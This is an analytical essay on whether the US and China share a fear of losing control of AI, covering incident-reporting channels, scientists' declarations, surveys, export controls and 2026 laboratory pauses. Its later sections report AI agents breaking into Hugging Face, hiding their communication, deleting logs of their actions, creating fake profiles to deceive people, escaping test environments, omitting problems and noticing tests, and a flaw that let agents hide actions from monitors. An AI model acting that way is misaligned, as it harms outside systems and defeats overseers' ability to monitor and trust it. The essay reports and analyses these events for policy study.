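American companies already disclose some accidents publicly. OpenAI, for example, said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. But a company chooses when to disclose, and its disclosure is weak evidence of what its government believes. A warning from Washington to Beijing that an American AI agent was inside a Chinese network would be much stronger evidence, if it came before the Chinese had noticed. It would also stop Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for an attack.

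The governments have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that closes a hospital. The Australian case would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's, since OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached any patient's records.

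An accident that stayed inside a laboratory might meet neither test. But a model's failed attempt to escape would be among the most useful incidents for the other side to hear about, and among the hardest to report, because describing it could reveal how capable the model was. Triolo says the channel's survival in periods of tension would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Each government would also have to learn of accidents from its own companies before it could warn the other. Triolo thinks both need technical staff to assess serious incidents and domestic rules that require major AI companies to report them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, by mid-November, public statements had not specified who would run the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche,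 who, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake an accident for an attack.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has some reason to report an accident, but none to announce its own attack. If one government told the other that an AI agent had escaped, the recipient would therefore have to decide whether the report was true or was meant to disguise an attack. Washington and Beijing could make such reports easier to believe by agreeing in advance which technical records would accompany them, but these are the records that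 each would least like the other to see.

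## Scientists' joint declarations and surveys of opinion

American and Chinese officials each doubt that the other's government fears uncontrollable AI, but leading scientists from the two countries have signed the same warnings since 2023. Many of these warnings came out of track two talks, which are unofficial meetings of people who cannot commit their governments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), credits such meetings with informing later talks between governments.

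### Five meetings

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Bengio and Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang, also at Tsinghua, is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

The numbers below come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They count people by where they work, and include Fu Ying, a retired Chinese diplomat, under China. The American figures leave out staff of the Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, and people with no listed employer.

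| Meeting | Signatories | In China | In the United States | What they wrote about control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | 6 | Future AI "may escape human control altogether" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 4 | The risk could grow greatly as AI approaches human intelligence |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 6 | Losing control could be catastrophic "for all of humanity" |
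| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 6 | Some of today's systems already undermine attempts to control them |
| London, April 2026 | – | – | – | Loss of control is one of the risks still ahead |

The 43 Chinese signatures at the first four meetings belong to 25 people. Yao signed every time.

At Ditchley the scientists asked governments to make developers register any model above a certain level of capability. Developers would also have to show regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross red lines. If a system did cross one, its developer would have to shut down every copy. The full text, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), does not define the red lines. In the English version the signatories believe that AI "may pose" an existential risk in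 the coming decades, while in the Chinese version they believe that it will.

They defined the red lines five months later in Beijing, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under these rules, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
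- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

A country could follow all five rules and still race. The rule on self-improvement, for example, allows AI to build its own successors as long as people approve and help. The signatories set a stricter standard for proving compliance. They wanted developers to show, perhaps by mathematical proof, that a system would follow the rules, but nobody knows how to prove that about a superintelligence. They proposed to enforce this mainly by excluding countries with weak regulations from world markets, which would matter less to a secret military project because it has nothing to sell.

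The Venice meeting went furthest towards limiting the race. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists called for an eventual international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. They also wanted research into ways for states to check each other's claims, including audits and mechanisms built into AI chips. These could supply the fifth link in the claim, that each side can tell whether the other is holding back. For now, though, they asked governments to cooperate on safety separately from their competition over capabilities, which governments could agree to without slowing down.

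By the Shanghai meeting, the signatories had evidence of AI systems deceiving people and no longer described the danger as mostly in the future. They asked for safety testing before and after release, red lines that outsiders could check, and research into systems that are safe by design. Hu Naying of CAICT, the state institute, who later wrote the Xinhua article on models that overstep their bounds, signed along with Hu's superior, Wei Kai. Other signatories included a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun and a researcher at Anthropic.

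In London, the scientists turned almost entirely to the danger of terrorists, criminals and lone individuals using AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens, according to the statement in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They expected people with few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and asked for legally binding rules on testing the most capable models and delaying their release. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as a later danger, and says the trouble with cyberattacks should serve as a warning of it. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) gives the same order of priorities.

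The founders were probably still worried about loss of control. But new hacking models had made the other danger urgent, and rivals find it easier to discuss because neither has to admit that its own engineers might fail. Scott Bessent has given much the same reason for talking to China. However, a government can act on everything in the London statement and still try to build superintelligence first.

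Singapore hosts a separate series of meetings on research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of one held in May 2026, with participants from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei. Its purpose is to attract investment in safety research so that the research keeps pace with AI's capabilities.

### Three open letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) listed three Chinese experts among more than 370 early signatories: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement does not explain how extinction would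 happen, so someone worried only about engineered plagues could have signed it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The preamble lists loss of control and extinction among the reasons, along with unemployment, lost freedoms and national security risks. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of the institute's newsletter that month, and a later copy of the site shows 71,390 signatures.

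At least three prominent signatories work in China. They include Yao and Zhang Peng, the head of the AI company Zhipu. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists Ya-Qin Zhang. Zhang Peng's signature is the most surprising because his company competes to build advanced models. But he gave up little by signing, since a prohibition would bind his competitors too and no government was about to impose one.

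Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI down, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary.

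akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, of whom 267 were anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, and Willison (2026) names Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that both companies endorsed the letter. With almost a quarter of the first signatories anonymous, nobody can count the Chinese ones from the list, but the four companies in Nolan's headline all belong to American firms.

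Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma. The letter fits a trust dilemma better, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company would make the same choice even if it could monitor its competitors. More than a thousand people who build these systems thought it was worth having the means to slow down together, which suggests that many of them would hold back if others did.

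### What a signature shows

These documents show that well-informed people in both countries are afraid of losing control of AI. Chinese scientists helped to write the warnings and published them in Chinese, so the fear does not come only from the United States. Some in China also have first-hand evidence for it, since CAICT has repeated some of the tests in which models attacked real systems.

Lists of signatories cannot show how common the fear is. Organisers choose whom to invite, and people who don't believe in the danger seldom attend meetings about preventing it. Signatories also endorse a text as a whole, so one may care about loss of control and another about bioweapons. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* looks at three prominent Chinese scientists and finds their concern broadly reasonable but sometimes "somewhat fuzzy" in the details.

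Company pledges have similar problems. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies promised to test their models and set up safety teams. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought this showed a surprising consensus with Western developers on the need for safeguards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue but warns that the search for common ground can hide how differently China views AI and its strategic importance. One source of confusion is the Chinese word *anquan*, which the English version of the pledge translates as "safety and security".

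None of the IDAIS texts discusses whether an uncontrolled AI would leave the country that built it worse off than its rival. Anyone who believes the Venice statement's warning of danger to all of humanity already accepts most of the third link. But no president or general secretary signed the statement, so someone would have to make the argument to them.

### How far the warnings travel

Several Chinese signatories are close enough to the government to pass the argument on. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the expert committee that issued China's eight AI principles in 2019. Fu Ying was a vice-minister of foreign affairs. Wei Kai and Hu Naying work for an institute under the industry ministry. After the Beijing meeting in 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red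 Lines*. That account comes from FAR AI, a partner in the dialogues, and does not name the officials.

Some of these scientists also helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to the worries of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and points to the Chinese figures who attended Bletchley and signed the extinction statement. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that wants to stop superintelligence, Xue, Zeng and Yao help lead the association. In July 2025 an official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed that the association had government support.

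The best-documented approach to the top leadership took place the same month. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who often warns that AI could escape control, visited Shanghai and met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Yao was there too. Hinton later told a vice-minister of science that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose head signed the Shanghai statement, thinks he probably raised loss of control with both men. The official accounts do not record which dangers they discussed.

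The official account, translated by CSET, records that Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured to the whole Politburo at its study session on AI in April 2025. Three months later he said publicly that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that hurried deployment might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. If he told Xi the same thing in April, Xi has heard much of the argument for shared fear from an adviser the Party chose.

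Nobody outside the Party knows whether Zheng raised such risks at the session. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI call it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that they were on the agenda. Helen Toner of Georgetown University is more doubtful, noting that the official account mentions neither superintelligence nor even language models, and that Zheng made his name in older fields such as computer vision. His public warning came after the session, so it may not reflect what he said there.

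At the session Xi called AI a potential "global public good", a phrase that Singer thinks came from scientists' statements such as the one from Venice. But the scientists had applied the phrase to AI *safety*, so if Xi did borrow it, he used it to promote AI itself rather than to warn about it. Premier Li Qiang spoke in similar terms that summer while promising to help poorer countries build up their technology.

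The public evidence of scientists' influence in China therefore stops short of the Politburo. Contributors to DigiChina singled out Xi's mention of *shikong* in July 2026 as new, but there is no public record of who brought him the term.

Scientists' warnings are easier to trace to politicians in the United States than in China. Bengio and Russell testified before the Senate in 2023. Ted Lieu, then a member of the House of Representatives, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The politicians whom the Future of Life Institute publicized as supporters in 2025 had mostly left office. They included Susan Rice, who advised Obama and Biden; Steve Bannon, who once advised Trump; and seven former members of Congress. "Pacing the Frontier" appealed directly to Trump's government, and seven weeks later Trump called the danger a hoax.

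### A test from the Cold War

The scientists in Beijing supported their appeal by citing the Cold War, when, they wrote, scientific and governmental cooperation "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the Venice meeting with the manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955, and with the meetings of Eastern and Western scientists that followed. The research on nuclear winter in the 1980s is a closer parallel, because it suggested that a country could destroy itself by winning a nuclear war.

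In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, estimated in the journal *Science* that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents, even in summer. Sagan argued that a country launching a first strike would therefore ruin itself even if its enemy never fired back. In Tan's formula for nuclear war, an attacker escapes ruin if its strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, but a nuclear winter would ruin the attacker anyway.

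Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a climate model in Moscow and also found severe cooling. Their work was not fully independent, because Aleksandrov had spent time at an American research centre and adapted an American model. Still, Soviet leaders could hear the result from their own scientists. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who promoted the research, also advised Mikhail Gorbachev.

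In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used the same words in a radio address in April 1982, more than a year before scientists published their research on nuclear winter, so the wording did not come from their findings. He knew about the research by the time of the summit, and in an interview in February 1985 he compared nuclear winter to the cold summer that followed a great volcanic eruption. The next month the Pentagon accepted that the danger might be real, but told Congress that the findings gave no reason to change American strategy and strengthened the case for missile defence.

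The scientists have a better claim to have influenced Gorbachev. In a 2000 interview, he said that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The climate scientist Alan Robock cites this as evidence that the research helped end the arms race, but the historian Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), found little sign that it changed policy. Gorbachev was looking back after 15 years, and he also had an economic reason to act in the 1980s, because the struggling Soviet economy could not easily afford the arms race. His testimony makes it likely that the research had some influence, but nobody can separate that influence from his other reasons.

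The case suggests that scientists' joint work can reach a leader and give him a respectable reason to do what he already wants. Reagan and Gorbachev also risked less by acting on it than Trump and Xi would by holding back from superintelligence. The Cold War leaders could give up the aim of winning a nuclear war and still keep thousands of warheads to deter each other. A government that gave up superintelligence would have no such protection if its rival cheated.

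### What surveys have asked

Surveys can correct for one weakness of declarations, because they also reach people who would never sign one. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published papers at leading AI conferences and journals. They worded the questions differently for different groups. The 15 per cent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is based on the results of this survey.

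| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How likely are future advances in AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| How likely is *human inability to control* advanced AI to cause the same outcome? | 10% |

Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. It was higher either because the groups differed by chance or because the mention of control made people more worried. Neither figure is precise enough to put into a formula for required trust, but they show that fear of losing control extends well beyond the people who sign letters, although most of those invited to take part did not reply.

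In an earlier survey, Grace and a different team asked 352 researchers in 2016 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and compared the answers by country. Researchers who had taken their first degree in China gave a median of 28 years for an even chance of this, against 76 years for those who had studied in the United States. This seems at odds with Jake Sullivan's impression that Chinese officials took AGI less seriously than Americans did. But many Chinese graduates in the field work abroad, scientists are not officials, and the survey predates ChatGPT by six years. The Chinese group's shorter estimates also don't show that it feared such machines more.

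The Chinese public is much more positive about AI than the American public. When the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries in 2024 whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, 83 per cent agreed in China and 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and prosperous than the country as a whole. The question is also about everyday products, so a person could agree and still fear superintelligence.

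Pollsters have asked Americans more direct questions. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025, shortly before it released its statement. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for the majority view, and people who have thought little about a subject tend to agree that dangerous things should be proven safe first. Some respondents might also change their minds if they thought China would go ahead regardless.

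Evidence about policymakers' views consists mostly of impressions, such as Aalok Mehta's of Washington and Sullivan's of Beijing. A poll of serving Chinese officials would be hard to trust, because few could safely contradict the Party's line to a stranger.

None of these surveys asked whether the builder of an uncontrolled superintelligence would lose along with everyone else. It would be useful to ask officials in both capitals whether it is worse for their own country to build a superintelligence and lose control of it, or for the rival to build one and keep control. Their answers would help show how much they need to trust the rival. The surveys also didn't ask what people in each country believe about the other side's fears. Pollsters could ask American officials how many of their Chinese counterparts fear losing control of AI, ask Chinese officials the same about the Americans, and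 compare the guesses with what each group says about itself.

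## What governments and laboratories have done

Officials in Washington and Beijing have written rules, spent money and blocked exports, and these actions offer some evidence of how much they fear losing control of AI. Polls have not measured this fear, but a government that held it would probably act differently from one that feared only its rival.

| | Fears losing control of AI | Fears only the rival |
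|---|---|---|
| Its own most advanced AI | Limits training until engineers can show that they control the result | Speeds up training |
| Accidents in its laboratories | Makes companies report them and tells the rival about some | Hides them if it can |
| Inspection | Offers to accept it if the rival does too | Refuses it |
| The rival's chips | May restrict them, but offers to relent in exchange for limits on both sides | Restricts them without such an offer |
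| Talks | Gives something up to get an agreement | Talks only when it costs little |

A frightened government that did not trust its rival might still race, as it does in several of the models. But it could require its companies to report accidents, and offer to accept inspectors, without falling behind. Not taking these steps is therefore better evidence that a government is not afraid than continuing to race is.

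### Washington's voluntary rules

The Trump administration began by removing obstacles for AI companies. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to win the race through faster innovation, more data centres and help from allies in staying ahead of China, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. Trump signed an order to speed up data centre permits at the same time.

In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme in which the government examines the most advanced models before companies release them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests he was reacting to the models' hacking abilities. A review before release can also come too late to prevent a loss of control, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during an internal test. Foreign nationals also temporarily lost access to Anthropic's models in June, which limited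 who could use the AI but not how capable it could become.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and put independent board committees in charge. Because it covers training, the accord comes closer to addressing loss of control than the June scheme did.

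Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The head of Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, so the companies will develop the standards together. None of the accord's four parts limits how capable a model may become or requires companies to report accidents to the government.

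On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first review by their board committees by the same date. It is too early to say whether they will comply.

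Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, which brings together officials from several agencies. It will report on AI's risks and opportunities in early 2027, but its stated purpose is to keep America ahead.

In a little over a year, the administration went from removing obstacles to asking for safety checks, which suggests that the hacking models and the accidents worried some officials. However, none of these measures reduced the United States' lead, and the country did not take even the easy step of requiring companies to report accidents.

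### Chips and model weights

Washington reserved its stricter measures for China. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that suppliers would need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power. They would also need one to ship chips to five other countries, including Singapore and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

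The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the chip export rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the talks with China on AI safety, so Chinese negotiators are discussing shared dangers with the head of a department that has just made it harder for China to compete.

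A government that feared uncontrollable AI might also cut off a rival's chips, but it could offer to restore them in exchange for limits on both sides. Trump instead told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Under that condition, nothing China did about safety would bring the sale forward. According to the same report, he had put off tougher limits before his trip to Shenzhen, telling reporters that "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He made this small concession for the sake of the relationship, without asking for limits on AI.

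In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, traces the chip controls partly to researchers who worried about AI safety and proposed restricting computing power to prevent anyone from misusing AI. He writes that American officials then applied the idea to China because they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. Triolo argues that the controls have since blocked international agreement on safety, because no rules can work worldwide without China.

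China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a very advanced model, which are the numbers that training produces. This would apply to any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights), or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering such exports immediately, before the rules were final.

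A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the country's planned export controls on AI would help ensure that the technology "remains under human control". But *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the danger the spokesperson described was hostile groups using AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. In ChinaTalk's view, the rules on advanced models mainly protect Chinese intellectual property. The controls would still let a Chinese company train a model of any size and use it in China.

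The Biden administration had planned to require a licence to export model weights above the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The Trump administration never enforced the plan and formally cancelled it in its November chip rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. China proposed a licence for exporting its most advanced models within about a month of the cancellation.

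### China's rules at home

Chinese AI companies face stricter rules at home than American ones do. They must register a chatbot before offering it to the public, and regulators check it largely for forbidden political content. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, also lists AI safety risks among the dangers officials should prepare for.

China's rules on AI agents are the most relevant to losing control. In May 2026 three government bodies, including the cyberspace regulator, issued guidelines that identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at noticing, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over its decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official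 at the regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

China is also drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that it would be the world's first. If China adopts it, Chinese companies will have a legal duty in an area where American companies have only made a promise. Unlike Amodei, Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside laboratories, although developers may commission outside assessments.

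These rules are the clearest sign of fear in either government's conduct. But they rest on the assumption that developers can stop a misbehaving agent, and The Standard observes that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable. Leaders who believe this would supervise their engineers closely while letting them build more capable systems.

China's tolerance of open-weight models also fits poorly with a fear of losing control. Anyone can download such a model, modify it and run it, so the developer cannot recall it if it proves dangerous. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet China's draft export rules would exempt technology that is already public and make licences easier to get for open-source AI. Chinese developers reply that security teams can inspect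 open models and use them for defence. Hugging Face used one to investigate July's attack after finding the more restricted American models less helpful.

Meanwhile, the Chinese state is paying for more AI. In January 2025, state-backed investors set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) fund for the industry. That August, the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through manufacturing, science and public services.

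### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Scott Kennedy and Jake Sullivan both think China cares more about applications than about AGI, and the AI Plus plan supports their view. Chinese companies would also struggle to pay for a race to superintelligence. In May 2026, Matt Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading Chinese AI companies that had gone public were worth about $20 billion.

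Alibaba's plans are hard to reconcile with the view that shared fear of uncontrollable AI restrains the race. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence that ends with AI improving itself. A year later the company announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far larger than most of today's, and the Chinese government has not told it to stop.

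American officials also suspect that China wants more than it admits. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training on their answers, though it did not accuse Beijing of approving them. ChinaTalk's figures support Daniel Remler's view that China is behind because it lacks computing power. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold in China's draft rules.

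There is little public evidence of a secret Chinese state programme. Triolo says the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army. More likely, some companies want to build superintelligence but don't have the chips, while the government neither stops them nor makes it a national goal.

China's restraint is no evidence of fear, because China has not yet decided against a superintelligence that it could have built. It would be much better evidence if China ordered Alibaba to limit the capability of its models, or if it remained restrained once Chinese companies had enough chips.

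### The accidents of 2026 and the pauses that followed

American laboratories did more to slow down in 2026 than either government, mostly after accidents. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported that the agents found a secret way to communicate and deleted records of their actions, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face alerted it. In a similar incident, Anthropic's agents created fake profiles to deceive people. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

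By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The main delays that year included these:

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer |
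| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI scrapped it and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and learns from its scores.

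During the summer pause, OpenAI kept working on its products and some research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

The pauses still cost money and took time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company that was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November.

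OpenAI resumed releasing more capable models within weeks. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing on the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It is also the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" level for helping to improve AI systems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

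Some safety test results got worse at the same time. In early tests, GPT-6.2 resisted attempts to get around its rules less well than GPT-6 and more often failed to mention problems it had met in its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals, said it was investigating the omissions, and restricted hacking requests so tightly that the model became less useful than its predecessor for legitimate security work. Even so, a company that feared its next model might escape would have had reason to fix these problems before release.

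### Did the warning shots slow the race?

David Tan predicts that accidents well short of extinction will not slow a race. The two governments have so far behaved as he expects, and neither is known to have ordered a laboratory to stop training a model. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Days after the September accident, Trump said that the United States would not put on the brakes. The governments did agree to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but laboratories can continue at full speed while it operates.

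The attack on Hugging Face was a weak test of Tan's prediction because it did far less harm than the disasters he had in mind. Governments might still react differently to an accident that killed people.

The laboratories fit his prediction less well, because OpenAI stopped important work after both of its accidents. Anthropic then delayed its next model without a new accident to force it. Amodei explained that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, the six-week pause was 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. Anthropic behaved rather like the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which slows down while its rival is still some way behind.

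An accident can also make a competitor more confident. In August Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that concludes from a rival's accident that its own safeguards work has more reason to race, because of the saviour premium.

### Other reasons to slow down

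OpenAI delayed the Astra model because of its hacking abilities. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a laboratory slowing a model because of cyber risk.

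Cyber risk and loss of control overlap in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which says that criminals could use the model to attack others, or that the model could launch an attack nobody had asked for. Restricting customers' access helps with the first danger, but the company also cut training computers off from the internet and monitored the model's reasoning, which mainly helps with the second. It held back its largest run partly to gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI therefore feared losing control of its agents, but these were agents its engineers could still shut down.

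Legal risk could explain some of the same precautions. Each of the organisations that OpenAI contacted might have grounds to sue, and a company worried about lawsuits would isolate its test computers regardless of its views on superintelligence. Legal risk explains less about Anthropic's delay, because the model does not exist yet and so has not harmed anyone.

OpenAI also let two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, review its internal systems. The groups published several weaknesses they found, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A company concerned only with lawsuits or its reputation would have had good reason to keep the reviewers out.

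Public pressure probably influenced the White House more than it influenced the laboratories. Trump signed the accord about five weeks before the midterm elections, after dismissing the danger as a hoax earlier that month. But the accord was more than an election gesture, since officials were still setting deadlines for the companies a month after the vote.

Anthropic's timing also invites suspicion. The company first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Waiting until after the sale may have avoided worrying investors, but it does not explain why the company would delay its next product at all. Dozens of engineers have already moved from improving models' capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees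 are following. Those are real sacrifices for a company whose main competitor had just released a new model.

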